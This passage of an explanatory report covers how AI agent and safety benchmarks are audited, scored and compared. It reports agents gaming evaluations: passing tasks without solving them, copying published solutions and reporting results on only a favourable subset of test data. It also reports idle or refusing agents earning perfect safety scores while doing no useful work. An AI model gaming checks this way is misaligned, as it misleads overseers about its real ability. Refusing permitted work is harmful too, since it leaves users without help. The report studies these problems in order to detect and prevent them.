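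A version that alternates between attacks and repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks. After at most three rounds, it could no longer exploit any tasks in WebArena or OSWorld. A different or stronger agent might still find exploits in the repaired benchmarks.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a similar test of 1,860 command-line tasks. Three leading models, told to look for shortcuts, found a way to pass 22% of the tasks without solving them.

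Both of these audits show how far agents could inflate their scores if they tried. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HackDetect, which looks for inflation in ordinary runs. A language model examines the record of each run for evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it and that the score rose as a result. The agent doesn't always have to use a shortcut for its score to be inflated. In one case, the scorer gave full marks to an empty submission.

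Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The share of runs with misleading scores ranged from 0% to 67% by benchmark, but for five benchmarks they had preselected suspicious runs, so those rates don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. The highest rate was for Frontier Science, where agents often found the paper behind a problem and copied its solution. Searching the web may have been within the rules, but the score then measured retrieval instead of the reasoning the benchmark was meant to test.

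Removing the flagged passes changes the comparison between the two models tested on Frontier Science:

| Model | Passed | Passed without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 283 of 480 (59%) | 99 of 480 (21%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 211 of 480 (44%) | 64 of 480 (13%) |

The gap falls from 15 points to 7. The adjusted rates are rough, because some agents that copied a solution might have solved the problem without it, and HackDetect misses some cases. On 53 runs that people had labelled, it found 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

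A benchmark's makers can also publish an audit alongside the scores. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, language models searched every leaderboard run for deliberate attempts to exploit the scorer, and people checked each finding that counted. The released data list each attempt with its score, along with 11 borderline cases, so readers can recalculate the leaderboard under a stricter or more lenient rule.

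### A later benchmark that reports against the checklist

Zhong, Li and colleagues used the checklist to assess their own benchmark, AGENT4SCI, in *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026). The benchmark tests whether agents can improve on the best published models for 25 scientific tasks. In a pilot with 12 tasks in their original form, agents gamed the evaluation on five, for example by reporting results only for a favourable part of the test data.

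The researchers then kept the test data away from the working agent, had a second agent calculate the scores and had a third agent check for cheating. The third agent found none in the main runs. When the researchers tested auditing agents from three developers on the five known cases of cheating from the pilot, all three caught every case. Five cases are too few to show how often subtler cheating would go undetected.

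Zhong and colleagues discuss task validity, outcome validity and reporting in a few paragraphs, and say the main gap is the lack of a human baseline. This is useful, but they don't go through the checks one by one, so a reader can't easily tell which ones the benchmark fails.

Agents can be tested unequally even on a benchmark that does well on the checklist. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved a usable result on its first run for only 13 of AGENT4SCI's 20 benchmarks, and the researchers reran it on the other seven until it saved one for each. They acknowledge that this probably inflates the model's average score.

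### When doing nothing counts as safe

All ten benchmarks in the 2025 assessment measure what agents can do. An agent that does nothing should score close to zero on such a benchmark, so a high score means the benchmark is flawed. The same agent gets a perfect score on many safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, because it never causes harm.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, measured how much this matters for agents that operate a phone. Their benchmark, PhoneSafety, contains 700 moments at which the next action could cause harm. In one, a user has asked for a song and the screen demands a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying and the unsafe one is to subscribe. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant does neither, but no harm results. The table gives results for five of the eight agents, on the 684 cases that the researchers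 could score automatically:

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | No useful action | No harm (safe or no useful action) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 75.4% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 65.2% |

AutoGLM is slightly safer than Gemini by the measure in the last column, although Gemini chose the safe action more than three times as often. AutoGLM usually avoided harm by failing to do anything relevant, so it could cause more harm if its developer made it more capable.

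One possible fix is to count only the cases in which the agent did something relevant. AutoGLM then acts safely 66.7% of the time and Gemini 85.7%. This comparison is also flawed, because it scores each agent on a different set of cases. AutoGLM acted in only 28.5% of all cases, and those may have been the easier ones. Tang and colleagues therefore report all three outcomes.

Broken tasks can make an agent look safer than it is, just as unreadable answers can. If an agent would cause harm in half of all tasks and 28% of the tasks are broken, its measured rate of harm falls from 50% to 36%.

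The checklist's two conditions still apply, but "ability" has to become "safe behaviour". An agent should pass an item only if it had a real chance to cause harm and avoided it by choice. Several checks would need to change accordingly:

| Check | What it would require of a safety benchmark |
|---|---|
| T.3, failed services | Count crashes and outages separately, not as safe outcomes |
| T.8 and T.9, solvable tasks | Show that an agent can carry out the harmful action in the test environment, and that a safe alternative works where the task has one |
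| O.g.2, changes elsewhere | Look for harm outside the part of the environment that the task concerns |
| R.13, trivial agents | Report the scores of an agent that does nothing and one that refuses everything, along with how much useful work each completes |

The last of these matters because a perfect safety score for an idle agent is often correct, so benchmark makers can't treat it as a bug to fix. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes the related argument that refusing is a poor general definition of safety for agents. Refusal leaves the user without help, and the safe course is usually to do the task within proper limits.

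Some recent benchmarks already record enough to distinguish agents that complete tasks safely from agents that avoid harm by doing nothing. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary requests that could have harmful consequences, and its safety score is the share of tasks with no violation in any of five attempts. An idle agent would score 100%, but the benchmark also distinguishes between completing the task safely and stopping to ask the user. Alt pairs SayDo's hazardous tasks with harmless ones and reports how many of the harmless ones each model fails to complete. A model that refused everything would fail all of the harmless tasks.

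## Designing and reporting a safety benchmark so that others can compare it

Readers are limited in how well they can compare results whose publishers didn't plan for comparison. For example, nobody can link suites A and B from their published scores because no model was tested on both. Benchmark developers and publishers can prevent many of these problems before release.

### Five choices that make comparison possible

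| What the makers do | What others can then do |
|---|---|
| Publish every answer and its score, item by item | Rescore the answers, count invalid ones, correct for templates and use the paired formula |
| Label each item with a type from a scheme that other benchmarks use | Recompute scores for a common scenario mix |
| Run a few reference models that other benchmarks also run | Link the scales and see which suite is harder |
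| Mark the answers with a common scorer as well as their own | Tell a safer model from a more lenient scorer |
| Put a version number on every score | Avoid comparing results from different tests |

Benchmark makers who can't do all five should start with the stored answers and the reference models. Other people can use the stored answers to relabel the items or add a second scorer years later, but by then the reference models may no longer be available to run. Models with open weights are the safest choice because anyone can keep a copy, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts online. At least three reference models are needed, because two aren't enough to test whether a link between scales is accurate.

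### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

The review by Yu and colleagues gives the broadest picture of current practice. They searched conference papers and preprints for safety-related keywords and read the benchmarks in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding. The sample isn't random, and they describe the exact counts as indicative.

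| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 (89%) |
| Tests only for known types of failure | 170 (81%) |
| Tests single exchanges, not longer conversations | 143 (68%) |
| Ties its definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 (38%) |
| States which risks it does not cover | 72 (34%) |

Fixed data makes models easier to compare because every model gets the same items, but it rarely reveals new kinds of failure. Only two of the 210 benchmarks were designed to find failures that nobody had anticipated.

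Yu and colleagues turn their ten recommendations into a checklist of 37 items, each marked with the effort it takes. On the probability and severity of harm, makers should:

- call a result an "observed rate", and keep "probability" for estimates that allow for how often such requests occur
- combine failure rates with data on real use
- justify any severity levels and say whether the steps between them are equal
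- report confidence intervals and agreement between judges, and test other wordings, random seeds and judge versions
- add a safety margin when they apply a result to real use.

As an example, Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark that takes its risk categories from government regulations and company policies. The benchmark fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and missed 15.

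### From failure rates to probability and severity

To show how a benchmark result could become an estimate of exposure, Yu and colleagues use the formula

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category.

They took Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from AIR 2024 and the shares from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Calibrated frequency |
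|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1.15% |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% |

(The paper's main table swaps some of the figures for the first two categories. These come from its appendix.)

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence differ by only four points, but the calibrated frequencies differ almost tenfold. The results are rough because real requests in a category may be milder than the benchmark's prompts. The formula also counts ambiguous answers, which AIR 2024 gives a middle score, as failures.

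Severity is harder to include. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate by a 1% share of jailbreak requests, a 0.2% chance of legal action, 3.6 million requests a year and damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

That figure is probably too low in one respect. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives a typical award. An expected loss needs the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull up. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that the paper reports, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher and the expected cost is near $175,000. But the calculation also treats every jailbreak request as a copyright request, which pushes the estimate up. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, and a benchmark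 maker who copies the method should publish every factor so that others can replace the weak ones.

Exposure estimates also measure something different from benchmark scores. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 gave inadequate answers equally often in suicide-attempt scenarios (12.5%). The estimated burden of harm was still about 14 times higher for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This difference matters to a regulator but doesn't help a school choose between the models.

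### Grading against reference models

MLCommons released version 0.5 of its safety benchmark in 2024 and used the feedback to develop AILuminate 1.0, which grades most models against a reference system. According to Ghosh and colleagues, that system is based on two small, relatively open models, and the reference rate is the higher of their rates of unsafe responses. At least two accessible models therefore always get "Good" or better. MLCommons now also lists AILuminate benchmarks for jailbreaks, agents and multimodal systems.

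Dividing a model's rate of unsafe answers by a reference model's rate can remove differences in difficulty between suites. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4% of items on an easy suite and 12% on a hard one, and the reference model's rates are 2% and 6%. The ratio is 2 on both suites. This works only if harder items raise every model's rate in the same proportion. If the reference model's rate on the hard suite were 9%, the ratio there would fall to 1.3 and the grade would rise from "Fair" to "Good".

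The method also adds the reference model's noise to the result. If two models give u₁ and u₂ unsafe answers, at rates p₁ and p₂, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from the ratio divided by F to the ratio multiplied by F, where

F = exp( 1.96 × √( (1 − p₁)/u₁ + (1 − p₂)/u₂ ) ).

Model 1 gave 10 unsafe answers on suite A's 100 items. If the reference model gave 8, the ratio is 1.25, or "Good", but the interval runs from 0.51 to 3.04 and includes "Fair" and "Poor". With AILuminate's 12,000 prompts and unsafe rates of 2% for both models, the interval runs only from 0.84 to 1.19. (The formula treats the two models' results as independent.) Reference grading therefore works much better for large benchmarks than for small ones.

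MLCommons sets a separate reference rate for each hazard, so the same grade can reflect different unsafe rates within one report. A model with an unsafe rate of 5% on two hazards would get "Good" on one where the reference rate is 5% and "Poor" on another where it is 1%. "Excellent" avoids this because it has a fixed limit of 0.1%, but even a perfectly safe model would miss that grade if the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers. Benchmark makers who use reference grades should publish the unsafe rates behind them. In its FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons also advises against relying on the benchmark alone.

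### Scoring the risk that a benchmark misleads

Designers can use BenchRisk, the rating by McGregor and colleagues, to check a benchmark's design before release. It lists 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark could mislead a decision-maker, and 196 mitigations. McGregor and colleagues built the list by reading the documentation of one benchmark after another and adding each new problem they found.

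Every failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, which experts estimate. Each mitigation reduces the likelihood, the severity or both by a set fraction. The benchmark then earns

points = original severity × 1 − remaining severity × remaining likelihood.

BenchRisk gives a severity of 0.8 to the failure mode in which developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. AILuminate restricts runs, which BenchRisk counts as reducing the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. This lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande earns no points here because anyone can run it freely. The effects of separate mitigations multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter.

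BenchRisk adds up the points for five properties and rescales each total to run from 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate 1.0 | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| MLCommons 0.5 | 21 | 34 | 48 | 36 | 66 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI, private items | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI, public items | 9 | 69 | 44 | 62 | 63 | 49 |
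| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |

MLCommons improved its benchmark most in consistency and longevity between versions 0.5 and 1.0, but the benchmark's coverage score barely changed. BBQ scored zero on longevity, which its average doesn't show, so McGregor and colleagues also report each benchmark's lowest score.

The numbers are based on expert estimates, and multiplying the reductions assumes that mitigations work independently. McGregor and colleagues also plan to let makers score their own benchmarks without providing evidence, because makers know details that outsiders don't. That would make the scores more complete but also easier to inflate. The list of failure modes is useful even to a maker who ignores the scores.

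### Audits without correct answers

Sometimes a buyer has to compare models before a suitable benchmark exists. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that can't find a safety benchmark for its language and services. In the paper's tool, SimpleAudit, a language model (the auditor) plays the user in a fixed set of scenarios, and the model under test (the target) replies. A judge then rates each conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. SimpleAudit converts the average rating to a 0–100 scale and reports the share of critical failures separately.

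Because there are no correct answers to check the judge against, Gautam and colleagues test the whole audit in three steps:

| Requirement | Test | Result for SimpleAudit |
|---|---|---|
| The score responds to a known difference in safety | Compare normal models with copies that have lost their tendency to refuse | With reliable judges and auditors, a random run of the normal model scored higher 89% to 100% of the time |
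| The target affects the score more than the auditor or judge does | Vary all three and split up the variation | Partial η² of 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge |
| The score is stable | Compare averages of fewer runs with the average of ten | For normal models, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine |

Partial η² is the variation that one factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The values for different factors can therefore add up to more than 1.

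The first result is strong but covers only one kind of safety difference. The second is less reassuring for a buyer, who usually chooses among normal models. For normal models alone, the figures were 0.86 for the target, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge, so replacing the auditor could change a score a lot.

The third result makes the scores look more stable than they are, because nine of the ten runs must have nearly the same average as all ten. Any independent noise of that size would shrink the gap from 8.3 to 0.9. The average of ten runs would still typically miss the long-run average by almost 3 points, so ten runs are enough to detect a difference of 14 points but not one of 2.

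Passing all three steps shows that the score reflects the target's behaviour. As Gautam and colleagues say, local experts still have to judge whether the scenarios capture what safety means in Norwegian public services.

They also applied the steps to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic designed to discover unexpected behaviour. Petri rates conversations on 38 dimensions. The dimension "concerning" passed every step, but "unprompted bizarre behavior" failed the first because it couldn't reliably distinguish normal models from their altered copies.

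Although both tools passed and ran on the same scenarios, Gautam and colleagues decline to compare the tools' scores. The target's partial η² was 0.20 for Petri's "concerning" dimension and 0.52 for SimpleAudit. This gap could reflect Petri's wider range of dimensions, its definitions, the way it builds scores or some other difference, and the experiment couldn't separate these causes. They are right to be cautious, because showing that both tools respond to safety doesn't show how to convert one score into the other.

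Gautam and colleagues apply the same rule within SimpleAudit, where changing the scenarios, rubric, auditor, judge or settings creates a new measuring instrument. The auditor matters especially, because a very strong one pushed all the normal models' scores down into a narrow band, which hid the differences between them.

Their Norwegian example shows why one score isn't enough. They compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3. The largest Borealis model scored 43.7, against 37.6 for the Gemma 3 model of the same size, and had fewer critical failures overall (15.3% against 22.8%). In scenarios about the Norwegian language, Borealis scored 1.6 points higher than Gemma 3, but its critical failure rate was also 3.8 points higher. They therefore recommend reporting scores, differences, critical failure rates and uncertainty together, along with the auditor and judge.

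### Official guidance and shared formats

Official guidance is more developed for running tests than for building them. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recommends that evaluators define what a test measures, keep versions of their code, and record the model, settings, prompts and scoring method. It covers existing automated tests but not agent evaluations or the design of new tests.

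ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that the US agency's document on statistical models is meant to correct practices that rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty. A benchmark maker can state what quantity a score estimates and give a margin of error for it.

A shared format for results is also emerging. A Stanford database stores results as a table with one row per model and one column per item, the form that item response theory and paired comparisons need. But these tables also need clear labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* page has a row for each of the 26 rated benchmarks, but identifies them only by codes and describes them as models. It has seven columns, although BenchRisk rates five properties. The other two are probably the mean and the lowest score, which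 would distort any analysis that treated them as separate items.

### A one-page reporting form for suite A

The form below uses the invented results for model 1. A maker could publish one for each model, with the item-level data attached.

| Entry | Suite A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of requests and tasks like those in suite A that the model handles safely in one attempt |
| Model | Model 1, version of 1 September 2026, default settings |
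| Items | 100, from 100 separate templates |
| Scenario mix | 80 direct harmful requests, 20 agent tasks |
| Attempts and invalid answers | One attempt per item; no invalid answers |
| Native scorer | Harm rating from 1 to 5, with 3 or more unsafe; judge and instructions version 1.0 |
| Result | 90 of 100 safe (95% interval 82.6% to 94.5%) |
| Result by type | Direct requests 76 of 80 (88% to 98%); agent tasks 14 of 20 (48% to 85%) |
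| Judge errors on this model | Flags 90% of unsafe and 2% of safe answers, based on 100 labelled answers of each kind, some from extra prompts |
| Corrected unsafe rate | 9.1% ± 7.3 points |
| Common scorer | Suite B's scorer marks 78 of the same 100 answers safe |
| Severity | Of the 10 answers marked unsafe, seven have a rating of 3, two have 4 and one has 5; the steps are not equal amounts of harm |
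| Probability in real use | Not estimated, because the mix does not follow real use |
| Reference models | 94%, 92% and 71% safe |
| Trivial baseline | A model that refuses everything is 100% safe and does no useful work |
| Data | Public scores and types for every item; ten public sample items; answers available to auditors |
| Not covered | Long conversations, repeated attacks, languages other than English |
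| Suitable comparisons | Models tested on version 1.0 with the same scorer |

Using a common scorer changes the comparison with model 2 most. When both models are scored with suite B's scorer, model 1 goes from leading by 10 points to trailing by 2 ± 8.5 points. The scenario mixes still differ, but readers can adjust for that too if the makers also publish the results by type for suite B's scorer.

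### What comparability costs

Publishing items lets developers train on them. The public and private ARC-AGI sets of abstract puzzles have similar BenchRisk scores except on longevity, where the private set scores 52 and the public set 9. As a compromise, designers can publish each item's score and scenario type under a code but keep its text secret. This allows paired comparisons and standardisation, but outsiders can't rescore the answers. An independent organisation could hold the answers and rescore them on request.

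Private items also lose their value over time. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) sets out a plan to replace AILuminate prompts when data show that they no longer distinguish between models or that they overlap with other prompts. MLCommons will keep reserve prompts, record who wrote each one and why, and check the balance of hazards and difficulty after every change.

Replacing a benchmark's items changes its scale, but running the reference models on both versions would show how much harder the new one is.

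The extra runs cost money, especially for audits with long conversations. SimpleAudit used an average of 422,000 tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes) per run, and Petri used 717,000. Ten runs on each of three reference models would take about 13 million tokens with SimpleAudit and 22 million with Petri. Calibrating the judge with 200 human labels per reference model would take 600 labels, which may well cost more than the computing. The benchmark's makers can reuse those answers and labels for later comparisons as long as the items and the definition of harm stay the same. MLCommons also needs agreements with model providers, because thousands of harmful prompts would otherwise trigger their abuse detection systems.

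A common standard could narrow what people test, and this drawback is the hardest to measure. If every benchmark used the same scenario types, developers would have less reason to look for other failures. AIR 2024's makers compared its detailed risk categories with three earlier benchmarks, the broadest of which covered only 71% of them. A common scorer could also impose one group's view of harm. Yu and colleagues cite research in which men rated the same answers as less toxic than women did. A single majority label would hide that difference.

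Benchmark makers can limit this risk by combining a shared core with items of their own. In a suite of 100 items, for instance, 70 could follow the common scheme and 30 could test for new risks, with a separate score for each part.
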